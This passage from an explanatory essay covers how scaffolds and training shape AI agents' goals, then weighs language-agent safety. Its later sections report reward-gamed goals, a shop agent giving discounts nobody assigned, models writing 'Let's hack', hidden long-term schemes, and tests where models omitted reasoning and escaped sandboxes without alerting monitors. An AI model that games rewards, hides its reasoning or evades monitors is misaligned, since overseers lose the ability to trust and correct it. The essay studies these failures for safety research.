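None of this establishes that people want money for its own sake. The worker may have miscalculated, and the young adults may have worried about what the present would mean to their mothers. Lea and Webley admit that an ingenious enough writer could stretch either theory to fit all the facts. *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006), a commentary on their article, also argues that the distinction is too loose to reveal much about money. Stronger evidence would come from people who kept working for a currency they knew could buy nothing.

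### What happens after the rewards stop

Psychologists have run a version of that experiment with tokens. In 1965 Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin described a psychiatric ward where patients earned tokens for jobs such as serving meals, and exchanged them for privileges and goods. Together, a group of 44 patients worked about 45 hours a day. When the staff handed out the same tokens whether or not anyone worked, the total fell almost to zero, and it recovered when patients had to earn the tokens again. In 1972 Alan Kazdin and Richard Bootzin reviewed such programs and found that behavior usually returned to its old level when the tokens stopped.

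So the tokens seem to have given the patients a goal without changing what they wanted. Allport reports the opposite from industry, where employees who sped up to earn a bonus kept working faster after it ended. Their faster pace may have become a habit, while the patients could decide each day whether to work at all.

Payment might also leave people less interested in a task than they were before. In 1971, Edward Deci gave 24 students a puzzle to work on in three sessions. In the second session, he paid half of them a dollar for each problem they solved. He also left every student alone for eight minutes in each session, free to read magazines or continue with the puzzle. The table shows the average number of seconds they spent on the puzzle during those eight minutes.

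| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in session 2 | 248 | 314 | 199 |
| Never paid | 214 | 206 | 242 |

With so few students, the result was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The paid students may also have been tired of the puzzle after spending so long on it in session 2. A 1973 study by Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett makes tiredness less likely as a general explanation. They promised a certificate to some nursery school children who already liked drawing. A week or two later, those children spent about 9 percent of their free time drawing, compared with 17 percent for children who got nothing and 18 percent for children who got the same certificate as a surprise.

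According to the usual explanation, which *The effect of choice and reward on motivation and performance* summarizes, people feel controlled by a promised reward and lose some interest in the task. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, pooled 128 studies and found that interest fell under three kinds of payment. The figures in the last column are based on the assumption that time spent on the task follows a bell curve, so they would be 50 percent if payment had no effect.

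| Reward for | Effect on later free time spent on the task (d) | Rewarded people who spend longer on it than the typical unrewarded person |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | −0.40 | 34% |
| Finishing | −0.36 | 36% |
| Doing well | −0.28 | 39% |

Judy Cameron and David Pierce had reached a milder conclusion in 1994 from about 100 experiments. The only harmful arrangement they found was promising people a tangible reward regardless of how well they performed (Cameron and Pierce, 1996, *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*). Even then, people liked the task as much as before and spent only slightly less time on it.

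The two sides agree that praise tends to increase interest and that a prize for merely taking part in an enjoyable task tends to reduce it. They disagree about payment for doing well, partly because they disagree about how to classify experiments. Cameron and Pierce complain that another review, by Shu-Hua Tang and Vernon Hall, counted seven studies as paying for good performance when six of them paid people just for doing the task. Cameron and Pierce found ten studies that paid for good performance, and overall these showed no harm to interest.

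Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001), in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, later separated dull tasks from interesting ones. Rewards increased people's later interest in dull tasks. On interesting tasks, tangible rewards reduced interest when people expected them and they depended only loosely on performance. This distinction limits how far an employer can apply the research, because *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* reports that nearly all the studies used simple tasks that people already enjoyed, such as puzzles and drawing. If Omar never enjoyed checking invoices, these studies give no reason to expect that a bonus would reduce his interest in it.

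Payment can therefore change what people want, but the change may undermine the goal the payment was meant to serve. A tester should compare behavior after a scaffold is removed with behavior both before and during its use.

### Minds, tasks and language models

A language-model agent's goal could be in its instructions, in another part of its scaffold such as a ledger, or in its weights. The instructions usually state the goal, but training made the model ready to follow them, much as Mei already wanted money before the experiment. Training can also add aims that nobody assigned, such as the eagerness to please that led Claudius to give discounts.

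Two writers on AI, 1a3orn and Thane Ruthenis, have debated whether more capable models will have more coherent goals of their own. 1a3orn doubts it. To gain more power to act, people earn money, study or befriend powerful people, while those who want to be less conflicted may take a long walk and think about what they really want. These activities compete for time, because capability mostly requires knowledge of the world and coherence requires knowledge of oneself. 1a3orn adds that people and language models both acquire a tangle of habits long before they can examine them.

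Ruthenis replied that tasks require coherence, whatever minds are like. For a shop to run for a year, something has to keep the ordering, pricing and bookkeeping directed at the same result. Any process that does this will act much like an agent with that result as its goal, whether the process is one mind, a firm or a model with a notes file.

A comment on the forum post *Agency and Coherence* shows how the length of a task can affect which agent does better. Suppose one agent never makes a mistake and takes 1 second per step. Another takes 0.99 seconds but makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps, and any mistake loses the race. The faster agent's chance of completing n steps without a mistake is 0.99ⁿ, so it wins most races of up to 68 steps but only 13 percent of 200-step races. If a scaffold caught nine out of ten of its mistakes and added almost no time, it could win most races of up to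 about 690 steps, although the agent itself would be no more reliable.

1a3orn largely accepted the point about tasks, but Ruthenis also made a stronger claim about minds. He argued that a highly capable mind would make itself coherent because its farsighted parts would bring the shortsighted ones under control. 1a3orn thinks a mind's data and environment usually shape it more than this internal conflict does, and that an environment may reward short-term behavior. *Agency and Coherence* partly supports Ruthenis, suggesting that training itself removes wasteful habits. An agent that went in circles, as Ana did with her lamp, would achieve nothing, so training would select against it. The post adds that this pressure is weaker when there are no other agents to exploit the waste.

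These positions lead to different predictions:

- If 1a3orn is right about minds, stronger models will do better at each task, but their choices across unrelated tasks still won't fit a single aim.
- If Ruthenis is right about tasks, systems that finish long tasks will act coherently while they do so, and systems that wander will fail.
- If Ruthenis is right about minds, sufficiently capable models will carry some aims from one assignment to the next and keep them without a scaffold.

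The first two predictions are compatible. In Shi and colleagues' online shops, agents that stopped working partway through the simulated year earned little, as the claim about tasks would suggest. But that claim becomes true by definition unless researchers measure coherence separately from success, for example by counting how often an agent undoes its own work.

1a3orn also pointed out that if models liked completing tasks, they would try to get more of them, as Allport's workman might well do, but they don't. Another participant disagreed, citing experiments in which OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 acted in ways that neither confusion nor obedience to instructions could fully explain. The dispute is about what goals models have beyond the current task, so an engineer can't settle it by watching an agent do its job well.

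### Crossing two goals with the scaffold

A better test is to give each agent one of two conflicting goals and run it with and without the scaffold. Suppose an engineer has copies of an agent run the same sandwich counter, telling some to maximize profit and others to minimize waste. The scaffold is a sales ledger with a weekly review. The agents work without the scaffold, then with it, then without it again. The engineer looks only at decisions where the goals conflict, such as whether to order extra sandwiches that will probably sell but may spoil.

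These invented figures show how often the agents would make the more profitable choice:

| What the ledger does | Assigned goal | Before | With ledger | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | Profit | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Channels | Less waste | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Supplies a goal | Profit | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Supplies a goal | Less waste | 40% | 85% | 40% |
| Changes the agent | Profit | 60% | 90% | 85% |
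| Changes the agent | Less waste | 40% | 85% | 80% |

If the engineer tested only the profit goal, the ledger would raise the figure from 60 to 90 percent in all three cases. Testing both goals lets the engineer calculate the average of the two groups and the gap between them. When the ledger channels, it helps each agent follow its instructions, so the average stays at 50 percent and the gap grows from 20 points to 80. When the ledger supplies a goal, agents chase sales whatever their instructions, so the average rises to 87.5 percent and the gap shrinks to 5 points. If the agent itself has changed, the results look the same as with a supplied goal until the engineer removes the ledger. The average then falls only to 82.5 percent instead of returning to 50.

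Real results may be mixed. If the ledger raised the profit group to 95 percent and the waste group to 45, the average would rise by 20 points and the gap by 30. The ledger would then be both supplying a goal and helping agents follow the goals they were assigned.

The engineer should add three comparison groups. The first should get no ledger, to show whether the agents' choices drift without one. The second should get no assigned goal, to reveal any preference left by training. The third should get a ledger that records spoiled food instead of sales. If agents in the third group start avoiding waste regardless of their instructions, the goal comes from what the ledger records, as Mei's came from her sheet.

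If the agents still favor profit after the ledger is removed, the cause is probably text left in the context window or the notes file, since using the ledger can't have altered the weights. If so, when the engineer starts a new copy with neither, its choices should return to 60 and 40 percent. The engineer can then give the old notes to a copy that has never used the ledger, to see whether the notes alone are enough to make it pursue sales.

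## Deciding whether to keep the structure outside or train it in

An engineer could record an agent working well with a ledger, then train the model to make the same choices without one. People do something similar through what psychologists call internalization, when they learn to do on their own what they first did with the help of a list or a teacher.

### From instructions to silent thought

Suppose a father tells his daughter to find the corner pieces of a jigsaw puzzle first. The next day she does a puzzle alone and says "corners first" aloud to herself, which psychologists call private speech. A few years later she only thinks it. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky believed that children learn to control much of their behavior in this order. *A proposal for monitoring the process of internalization following Galperin's conception* states his general rule that mental functions appear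 first between people and then in the mind.

Vygotsky thought children rework the speech as they absorb it. They drop words they don't need and give the remaining ones private meanings, so the girl's silent version may be much shorter than her father's advice. *Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015) contrasts this with the view of John B. Watson, the founder of behaviorism, who thought that talking to oneself simply gets quieter until it is silent.

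Private speech is common between the ages of 3 and 8 and peaks at around 5, before whispering and muttering replace it. Children use more of it on harder tasks. Fernyhough and Fradley (2005), in *Private speech on an executive task*, studied this in 46 children aged 5 and 6 solving the Tower of London, a puzzle in which players rearrange objects on pegs to match a pattern. People of any age tend to talk to themselves more when they first struggle with a task and less as they master it, according to Liang, Tay and Dennis (2026), in *Private speech*.

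Talking to oneself might only be a sign of effort, so the best evidence that it helps comes from experiments that block it. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe an experiment in which children did the Tower of London puzzle while either repeating a word, which makes it hard to talk to oneself, or tapping a foot. Repeating a word hurt their performance more than tapping did, especially among children who otherwise talked to themselves a lot, but only when the researchers had told them to plan ahead.

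Adults rely on inner speech too, but less when their surroundings remind them what to do. In another experiment, they had to switch between ways of judging a figure. Repeating words slowed their switching when the cue on the screen was a single letter, such as "S", but not when it was the full word "SHAPE". Inner speech and a printed reminder seem to do the same job here, so having one reduces the need for the other.

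### Taking help away gradually

In 1976, David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described how a tutor helped 30 children aged 3 to 5 build a pyramid from interlocking wooden blocks. The tutor let each child do as much as possible alone and stepped in when the child got stuck. The youngest children mostly needed her to keep them interested in the task, while the oldest mostly wanted her to confirm what they had done. Wood and colleagues called this help scaffolding, because the tutor removes it as the child learns to manage without it.

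Their study had no comparison group, so it couldn't show that this way of teaching works better than others. In 1978, Wood and two other colleagues ran a small experiment comparing four ways of teaching a similar task. Children did best alone afterward when the teacher had given more help after each failure and less after each success.

### An abacus in the head

The mental abacus is an unusually clear example of people learning to work without a device. Each column of a Japanese abacus has one bead worth five and four beads worth one each. A user adding 4 to 3 has only one unit bead left, so she moves the five-bead into place and takes one unit bead away, leaving 7. Students practice these moves on a real abacus for months, then learn to picture the beads and make the same moves in their heads.

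The interference experiments suggest that mental abacus users do use a picture. Speaking while calculating severely disrupts untrained college students but has less effect on mental abacus users, who are disrupted more by making unrelated hand movements. *A comparison of mental arithmetic performance in time and frequency domains* describes Giyoo Hatano and colleagues' study of 54 abacus users of varying skill. The more skilled they were, the less a verbal task disturbed their memory for digits, and the more a visual task did.

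A physical abacus can have many more columns than a mental one. Michael Frank and David Barner studied children in India for *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus* (2012) and concluded that the children store each column as a separate item in visual memory, which limits them to three or four columns.

*Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format* (Barner, Alvarez and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomized trial that tested what else the training improves. It included 204 children, aged 5 to 7 at the start, at a school for low-income families in Vadodara, India. For three years, half of them had three hours of abacus lessons a week, and the other half had three extra hours of ordinary mathematics. The table shows the difference between the groups at the end. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

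| Test | Advantage of the abacus group (d) |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.60 |
| Place value | 0.28 |
| Standard calculation test | 0.24 |
| Verbal working memory | 0.26 |
| Spatial working memory | 0.05 |
| Mental rotation of shapes | −0.06 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.60 means that about 73 percent of the abacus group did better at arithmetic than the average child in the other group. But the abacus group started ahead in arithmetic by chance. After adjusting for each child's starting level, Barner and colleagues still found gains in arithmetic and on the standard calculation test, but no consistent gains in memory or mental rotation. They advise caution about the size of the benefit until somebody repeats the trial.

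The children had therefore learned a procedure without improving the abilities it depends on, much as the Vai who could read only their own script did better mainly at tasks close to letter writing. The benefit also depended on those abilities, since only children who started with above-average spatial memory for the group improved more at arithmetic than similar children in ordinary lessons. If a school took away the real abacuses after three years, some children would have a fast new method, but others would have little to replace the device.

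### Training a model to work without its scaffold

The counterpart in language models is simplest when the scaffold is only text. Suppose the owner of the online shop wants her agent to check its list of banned suppliers before every order without a reminder. An engineer could:

1. Run the model on practice orders with an instruction to check the list.
2. Keep the runs that went well.
3. Delete the instruction from the records, leaving the orders and what the model did.
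4. Adjust the weights so that the model becomes more likely to take the recorded actions when it sees only the order.
5. Test it on new orders without the instruction.

The fourth step reduces a number called the loss, which for each recorded action is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gives to that action. If the model would check the list 20 percent of the time without the instruction, the loss is 1.61. If training raises that to 90 percent, the loss falls to 0.11.

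*SkillCore* (2026) traces this method to work by Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic in 2021. They trained a model to behave without a long prompt much as it had with one, and called this context distillation. In 2024 Ping Yu and colleagues applied the idea to written reasoning by having a model reason at length, then training it to give the resulting answers directly. They called this System 2 distillation, after psychologists' name for slow, deliberate thinking. It worked with several ways of reasoning but mostly failed with step-by-step mathematics.

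*SCAFFOLD* (2026) trains web agents to plan in a similar way. The agents start with a library of reusable skills. *SCAFFOLD* keeps their successful runs and trains the model on both the actions and the sequence of skills, so that it learns which skill to use next. The improved model then produces new runs for another round of training.

### Learning to keep notes

Since 2025, researchers have also trained models to manage their own memory, mostly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. MemAgent (2025) reads a long text in pieces and rewrites a short memory after each one. Nobody tells it what to remember, but it scores well only if its memory contains what it needs to answer a question at the end. After training on texts of about 32,000 tokens, it could answer questions about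 texts of 3.5 million tokens with little loss of accuracy.

MEM1, from the same year, similarly rewrites a compact memory at every step. Context-Folding lets an agent work on part of a task separately and keep only a summary of the result. On long tasks, it did at least as well as ordinary agents with about a tenth as much text in its context window.

These models have learned to use the scaffold but have not absorbed its contents, so they still need somewhere to write, just as a skilled bookkeeper still needs a ledger. Similarly, *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learned to consult an outside workspace less often and more selectively but kept the workspace.

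Other researchers take the support away, much as Wood's tutor did. In *SkillScaffold* (2026), the model first tries each task several times alone and is offered written skills mainly when those attempts fail. With this help, its success rate rose by 21.1 percentage points on tasks it had always failed alone, but barely changed on tasks it had always solved alone.

The researchers then picked tasks where the skills had helped early in training, and tested the model on them later with the skills turned off. Its success rate had risen by 29.6 points on simulated household chores, 65.0 on science tasks and 16.6 on customer service. The 19.7-point rise on simulated shopping could have been due to chance. The model had practiced on these same tasks, so the results show that it no longer needed the skills for them, but not how well it would handle new tasks.

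### Removing a complete scaffold

Ye and colleagues tested models on new tasks after removing a much larger scaffold, which had its own tools, rules, skills and memory. They used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on three kinds of task: editing spreadsheets, using everyday apps, and working out which chemicals could react to form a given compound. The trained model kept only a minimal scaffold for running computer commands. The table shows the share of tasks each version completed.

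| Task | Untrained, minimal scaffold | Untrained, full scaffold | Trained, minimal scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 31.0% | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| Apps | 26.8% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Chemistry | 12.0% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Average | 23.3% | 41.7% | 44.3% |

The trained model's small lead over the full scaffold could easily be chance, because there were at most about 100 tests of each kind. But its 21-point gain over the untrained model is too large to dismiss as chance. Training recovered less of the scaffold's benefit in chemistry, where the full scaffold also supplied knowledge about reactions and a program for checking chemical formulas. Ye and colleagues conclude that procedures are easier to internalize than deep knowledge of a subject.

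They didn't get these results by copying runs made with the full scaffold. Instead, the small model worked with the minimal scaffold while a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed each step before it took effect. The reviewer could read rules adapted from the full scaffold, and made the smallest correction that would satisfy them. In chemistry, Ye and colleagues compared this with other sources of training runs:

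| Training runs | Runs that succeeded | Small model's success after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal scaffold | 52.0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full scaffold | 62.0% | 3% |
| Small model, full scaffold | 39.4% | 12% |
| Small model, reviewer without the rules | 44.2% | 11% |
| Small model, reviewer with the answers | 98.6% | 15% |
| Small model, reviewer with the rules | 59.4% | 30% |

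The small model scored 12 percent before any training, and most of these methods barely changed that. Training it to copy runs GPT-5.6 Sol made with the full scaffold lowered its score, because it kept trying to use tools it no longer had. The comparison included both failed and successful runs, so it isn't a complete test of the five steps above, but it does show that deleting an instruction from a record is much easier than deleting a tool.

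Success rates can also hide the loss of particular habits. Ye and colleagues listed 28 habits and, for each one, identified the tasks where the untrained model showed it only with the full scaffold. On average, the trained model showed a habit in 82.3 percent of those tasks. It inspected spreadsheets before editing them in all 32 relevant tasks, but it retrieved every page of a long list in only 21 of 53. An agent that doesn't retrieve every page might miss a banned supplier on page two.

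### When the tools change

A habit that a model learns with one set of tools may not carry over to another. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on programming tasks in four scaffolds. They compared two ways of scoring its attempts, then tested it on 500 new tasks in the same scaffolds and in one it had never used.

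Reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate by an average of 0.48 or 0.77 percentage points in the familiar scaffolds, depending on the scoring. In the new scaffold, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points. None of these changes was clearly different from zero. The best and worst familiar scaffolds differed by 7.13 points. The model solved fewer than 10 percent of tasks in any of them, and stronger models might learn more that carries over to new scaffolds. But a company with a weak model would gain more from choosing a good scaffold than from this training.

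*HarnessBandit* (2026) reports a more mixed result for an even smaller model. Training made the model more capable but no more reliable on new tasks in a new scaffold. It raised the share of tasks the model completed at least once in three attempts, but the share completed on all three stayed at 26.7 percent.

One remedy is to train with many scaffolds. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used small ones built from interchangeable parts, to make the model's methods less dependent on a single set of tools. It avoided full commercial scaffolds partly because they contain many instructions that the score doesn't measure, and a model can learn to ignore those instructions. For example, if the shop owner's engineer scored practice runs only on sales, training could weaken the agent's habit of checking for banned suppliers.

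### How far the comparison with children goes

Ye and colleagues' small model learned most from corrections to its own attempts, and little from a stronger model's complete solutions. This resembles good tutoring in one respect, because Wood's tutor also started from what each child was already doing.

But children have more control than models do over what they absorb. The girl with the jigsaw can ignore her father's advice, shorten it, or say it aloud again when a puzzle gets hard. A developer chooses a model's practice tasks, decides which runs count as good and starts the training. Some of the training material comes from the model's own attempts, but the model doesn't decide what to keep. The difference is large but still one of degree, because parents and schools also choose much of what children practice.

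When a model talks like a child, that is weak evidence that a similar process produces the talk, because a model can learn from text how children talk without needing the talk to build anything. Liang and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was a small child alone with some blocks, and sorted its 509 remarks into ten types. The proportions of the types had a correlation of 0.93 with those in one study of children's private speech, but only 0.01 with those in another.

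A trained agent that stays steady without its scaffold passes the removal test. In a practical sense, the steadiness then belongs to the agent, even if someone else chose the goal it serves.

### What to train in and what to leave out

Training saves money when a company uses the same procedure very often. Ye and colleagues' trained model read 222,000 tokens per spreadsheet task, compared with 516,000 for the untrained model with the full scaffold. Suppose a million tokens cost $0.50 and training costs $1,000. The company would save about 15 cents per task and recover the training cost after about 6,800 tasks. If it replaced the model, it would have to pay for training again, whereas it could reuse the old scaffold and only retest it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) also notes that the choice between weights and outside resources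 affects what survives a model update.

A company with several kinds of work may also have to train several models. When Ye and colleagues trained one model on all three kinds of task, its average success rate was 35.8 percent, compared with 44.3 percent for separate models for each kind.

Outside structure is much easier to revise. If Northway fixes its kettles, the shop owner can lift the ban by deleting one line from a file. If the engineer had trained the ban into the weights, lifting it would take more training and then tests to check that the model hadn't also become careless about other suppliers. A possible compromise is to store a skill in a small, separate set of weights that engineers can attach or remove. *SkillCore* describes a system called LatentSkill that does this, although someone still has to choose the right set for each task.

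Training can also remove a readable record. A teacher can hear a five-year-old plan aloud but has to ask a ten-year-old what she is thinking. Similarly, an owner can read a rule in a notes file but can't find it by inspecting the model's weights. System 2 distillation also removes the written reasoning, which makes mistakes harder to trace and matters for safety.

Some of an agent's structure can be trained in while the rest stays outside. *SkillCore* trains general procedures into the weights and keeps skills for particular tasks outside them. In *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026), a generator kept part of its scaffold's benefit after training, and adding new outside skills then improved its results on three of four tests.

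The engineer could train the shop's model to check suppliers before each order, since that habit should stay useful for years, and keep the names of banned suppliers in a file the owner can edit. If the trained model still skips the check on one order in a hundred, the checkout program can read the same file and block any order from a banned supplier.

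## Judging whether consistency from outside is safer than consistency in the weights

Rules in a file are easier to read and change than habits in a model's weights. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that people are less likely to lose control of an advanced AI system if its goals and plans are in ordinary language.

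### The case for language agents

A language agent, in their sense, is a language model plus files of ordinary sentences that serve as its beliefs, goals and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town of such agents. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day asking people to vote for him. Anyone who wondered why could read his goal and plan in a text file.

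Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare language agents with agents that learn a goal from rewards. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent flipped the red brick over instead. In another, agents learned to open chests with keys in places that had many chests and few keys. In a new place with many keys and few chests, they collected keys for their own sake. A language agent would get its instructions in English, so nobody would have to express the goal as a reward. It could also work out that spare keys are useless.

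To illustrate the benefit, they start from four probabilities suggested by Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk. The probabilities assume that someone has built artificial general intelligence, which they think of as an agent that can carry out complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. Each step also assumes that the ones above it have happened.

| Step | Carlsmith | With modest reductions | With large reductions |
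|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 65% | 49% | 32.5% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | 10% | 1.9% | 0.05% |

The modest reductions make a catastrophe about 5 times less likely, and the large ones make it 200 times less likely. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini chose the sizes of the reductions themselves, so the reliability of the calculation depends on how strong their reasons are for thinking language agents are safer.

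In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler had already proposed building advanced AI from limited parts. He objected that people usually imagined such systems as a single rational mind, although real AI systems mostly perform tasks for their users. According to Shah's (2019) summary, Drexler expected a large collection of services, each built for a bounded task such as translation or medical diagnosis, that together could surpass human abilities before anyone built an all-purpose agent. A translation service doesn't need plans that outlast the translation. Any steadiness over months would have to come from the way people connected the services, and people could disconnect them.

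### Checking the premises

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument holds only if the files show what the agent is really trying to do. But someone who read only Claudius's instructions wouldn't have predicted all its discounts.

Training matters more now than it did in 2023. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini warned that developers would have a reason to invest in reinforcement learning if language agents fell behind. Developers now use it to train the models inside language agents, even to teach them to take notes. A badly designed reward can therefore give an agent the wrong goal even when the instruction in its file is perfect.

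Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider an advanced model with goals of its own, which might plan a Valentine's Day party to secretly serve those goals. They reply that the model wouldn't know its answers were steering an agent. That is no longer a safe assumption. Fan and colleagues, for example, told their agents how the scaffold would delete old text.

Their better reply is that the weights don't change while an agent works. A model with a long-term scheme would have to write it into the agent's memory, where people could read it, just as the shop's agent needed a note to remember the kettle ban. But a model with a simple bias, such as a slight preference for one supplier, could act on it in every order for a year without writing anything down.

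They also suggest having an older model grade each plan for danger, or letting the agent act only if ten copies of the model recommend the same plan. But ten copies have the same weights, so they may all miss the same problem, as Claudius and its CEO both did with the onion contract. An older model has different weights, but it may not understand a much stronger model's plans.

Editing a file helps only if the agent obeys the new version. In He and colleagues' simulated startup, one agent wrote down a rule to do one task at a time and then accepted four. An engineer can test whether an agent obeys its file by editing the goal and checking whether the agent's behavior changes.

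Drexler's services are also harder to keep separate now that one general model can do many jobs, as it did in Anthropic's shop. If a planner keeps many narrow services working toward one result, the whole system may act much like an agent pursuing that result, as Ruthenis argued about long tasks.

### When a scaffold serves a bad goal

A scaffold can help with a harmful goal as well as a good one. Suppose a harmful project takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time would complete the project in about 0.6 percent of attempts. If a scaffold caught enough mistakes to raise the per-step accuracy to 99.9 percent, the same model with the same weights would complete it in about 90 percent of attempts.

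A developer can't prevent this just by keeping its own scaffold safe. Scaffolds are ordinary programs, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's examples include AutoGPT and BabyAGI, whose code is public. Someone who downloads an open model can attach any scaffold to it, and the developer can't read or edit that scaffold's files.

Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that language agents would probably make the world more dangerous, because an agent that is easier to direct is also easier for criminals to direct. Kirk-Giannini replied in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that most of the good and bad uses of AI that Yum weighed, such as cancer detection and surveillance, would arrive with or without language agents. A fair comparison would count only the difference language agents make, and would include the risk of losing control of AI, which Yum left out.

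Suppose language agents cut the risk of losing control from 10 to 2 percent but raised the risk of catastrophic misuse from 5 to 8 percent. The total risk would fall from 15 to 10 percent, and language agents would be worth having. If they instead raised the risk of misuse to 15 percent, the total would rise to 17 percent, and they wouldn't be worth having. These figures are invented, and neither writer offers real ones. Kirk-Giannini is right about how to compare the risks, but that doesn't settle whether language agents lower the total.

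Withholding scaffolds wouldn't make a powerful model safe either. Hägele and colleagues expect some future failures to look like industrial accidents. An agent that forgets which valve it has closed could cause an explosion that nobody wanted. A checklist probably makes an agent safer if it must operate the valves, but keeping it away from them is the better precaution if nobody has tested what goals it pursues.

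### Whether written reasoning still reveals what a model is doing

A goal file records what somebody told the agent to do, but not how the agent chose a particular action. To learn that, overseers have relied heavily on its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual arrangement, in which one leading model reviews another's actions and written reasoning.

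In 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and other organizations published a joint paper on this method. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, gave two reasons why the text can be revealing:

- Necessity: the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces the next piece of text. Longer reasoning has to pass through the text, much as most people need paper to multiply 43 by 87.
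- Habit: models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Some that misbehaved in tests had written remarks such as "Let's hack".

A chain of thought gives much weaker assurance when a model writes out its reasoning from habit rather than because the task requires it. If the model can do a harmful task without writing anything down, a harmless-looking chain of thought is little evidence that it isn't doing that task. Even on hard tasks, the text may contain only part of the reasoning.

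Korbak and colleagues warned that people might lose the ability to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. The text could drift away from ordinary English if training rewards only correct answers, or become a less accurate account of how the model decides if training rewards reasoning that looks good. Newer designs might also reason without words. The researchers asked developers to measure how much the text reveals, publish the results, and consider going back to an earlier version of a model if training had made it harder to monitor.

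Early measurements were fairly reassuring. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, though monitoring was not perfect. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models had little control over what their written reasoning contained, which suggested they would also struggle to hide things in it.

By November the outlook was worse. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that models that got better at predicting text during initial training could also solve more problems without written reasoning. Some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, and training on text written by other models, could give a model more control over what it wrote. They call both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor,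 but they expect the chain of thought to become less useful to monitors as models become more capable. In the blog post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects more evidence for the link with text prediction and asks all leading developers to publish their own figures.

AISI reached a similar conclusion in December from its pre-release tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the results. Without writing out its working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for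 the hardest problems earlier models could solve this way.

Recent models were also better at leaving things out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they still struggled to do so throughout very long texts. In other tests, researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can do. In the weakest sandbox, recent models more often escaped without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. These tests measure what models can do when instructed, not how often they would try it in ordinary use. The model with the highest success rate was a version without its usual safeguards, but it still refused to try in 64 percent of its runs.

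Knowing about the problem hasn't been enough to stop it. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had helped write the 2025 joint paper. OpenAI did publish the kind of measurement the paper asked for. But it released Astra even though its own safety document, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about misbehavior than earlier models' did.

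All this weakens the case for language agents, because an agent's written plan may leave out reasoning done inside the model. This problem affects long projects less than single decisions. A model that can silently do work that would take a student 40 minutes still has to write notes to remember a detailed plan after the scaffold deletes the old text. An overseer can therefore learn more from the notes about an agent's months-long plans than about why it took a particular action.

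Researchers are looking for other ways to oversee models. *Loss of oversight*, a forum post about an earlier AISI report, says many experts thought developers could eventually train models to be easier to oversee. Most of these methods are at an early stage, and the experts disagreed about whether a model that became open during training would stay open in real use.

### What rules do in human institutions

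Written rules have restrained officials for centuries. Dana's spending limit keeps her from overpaying a friend for a pump, and the officials Weber described had to keep files that others could check. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that AI systems that nobody can monitor undermine this kind of accountability.

But rules and records can also help an organization carry out harmful orders. Before the Second World War, the Netherlands had unusually complete population registers, which recorded people's religion. After the German invasion in 1940, most Dutch officials stayed in their posts, and the occupiers used the registers to find and deport Jews. The Nazis murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, a much larger share than in Belgium or France, and historians consider the registers one of several reasons for the difference. In 1943, members of the resistance attacked the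 Amsterdam registry and destroyed some of its records.

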